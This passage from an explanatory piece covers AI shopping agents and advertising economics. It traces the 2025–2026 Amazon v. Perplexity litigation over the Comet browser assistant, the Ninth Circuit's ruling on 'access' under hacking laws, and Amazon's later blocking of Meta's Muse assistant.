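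Publishers and shops would object that advertising pays for the pages the agent reads. A person with an ad blocker still visits the site and may subscribe or buy something else, while an agent that takes one fact and leaves gives the publisher almost nothing. If many people used such agents, sites could charge the agents for access, shut them out, or hide ads from blockers. Hiding ads would hurt users by making paid content harder for everyone to identify.

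A booking site has less reason to complain than a newspaper, because it can earn a commission when the agent books. But it also sells positions in its listings, and hotels will pay less for a position that agents ignore.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, are in a lawsuit over whether a shop can legally keep agents out. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

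On March 9, 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from protected areas of Amazon's store (Law360, *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com*, 2026). Perplexity appealed, arguing that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. It held that the assistant is a tool and its user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity. The court also found that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On September 10, it left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

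The decision relied on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions in return. In EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), civil liberties and technology groups stressed that only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon's servers. Sponsored listings on the screen would therefore normally reach Perplexity's model in the screenshot, but the user's computer could cover or remove them first without touching Amazon's systems.

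The court didn't rule on removing ads, and it limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in these hacking laws. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a lawyer's commentary, notes that Perplexity may still face other claims. The law blogger Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users.

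Amazon has since turned to contract law. In September, it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and it blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, from its store. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that people who sent Muse to shop there saw a message about Amazon's conditions of use. The company objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalized parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

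Amazon reasonably wants to know which visitors are agents, since a shop could then avoid charging advertisers for agents' clicks. But identifying agents would also make cloaking easier for dishonest sellers and strengthen the shop's bargaining position. A shop could admit only agents that leave its sponsored listings in place, and the August ruling doesn't appear to prevent it from putting that condition in its terms.
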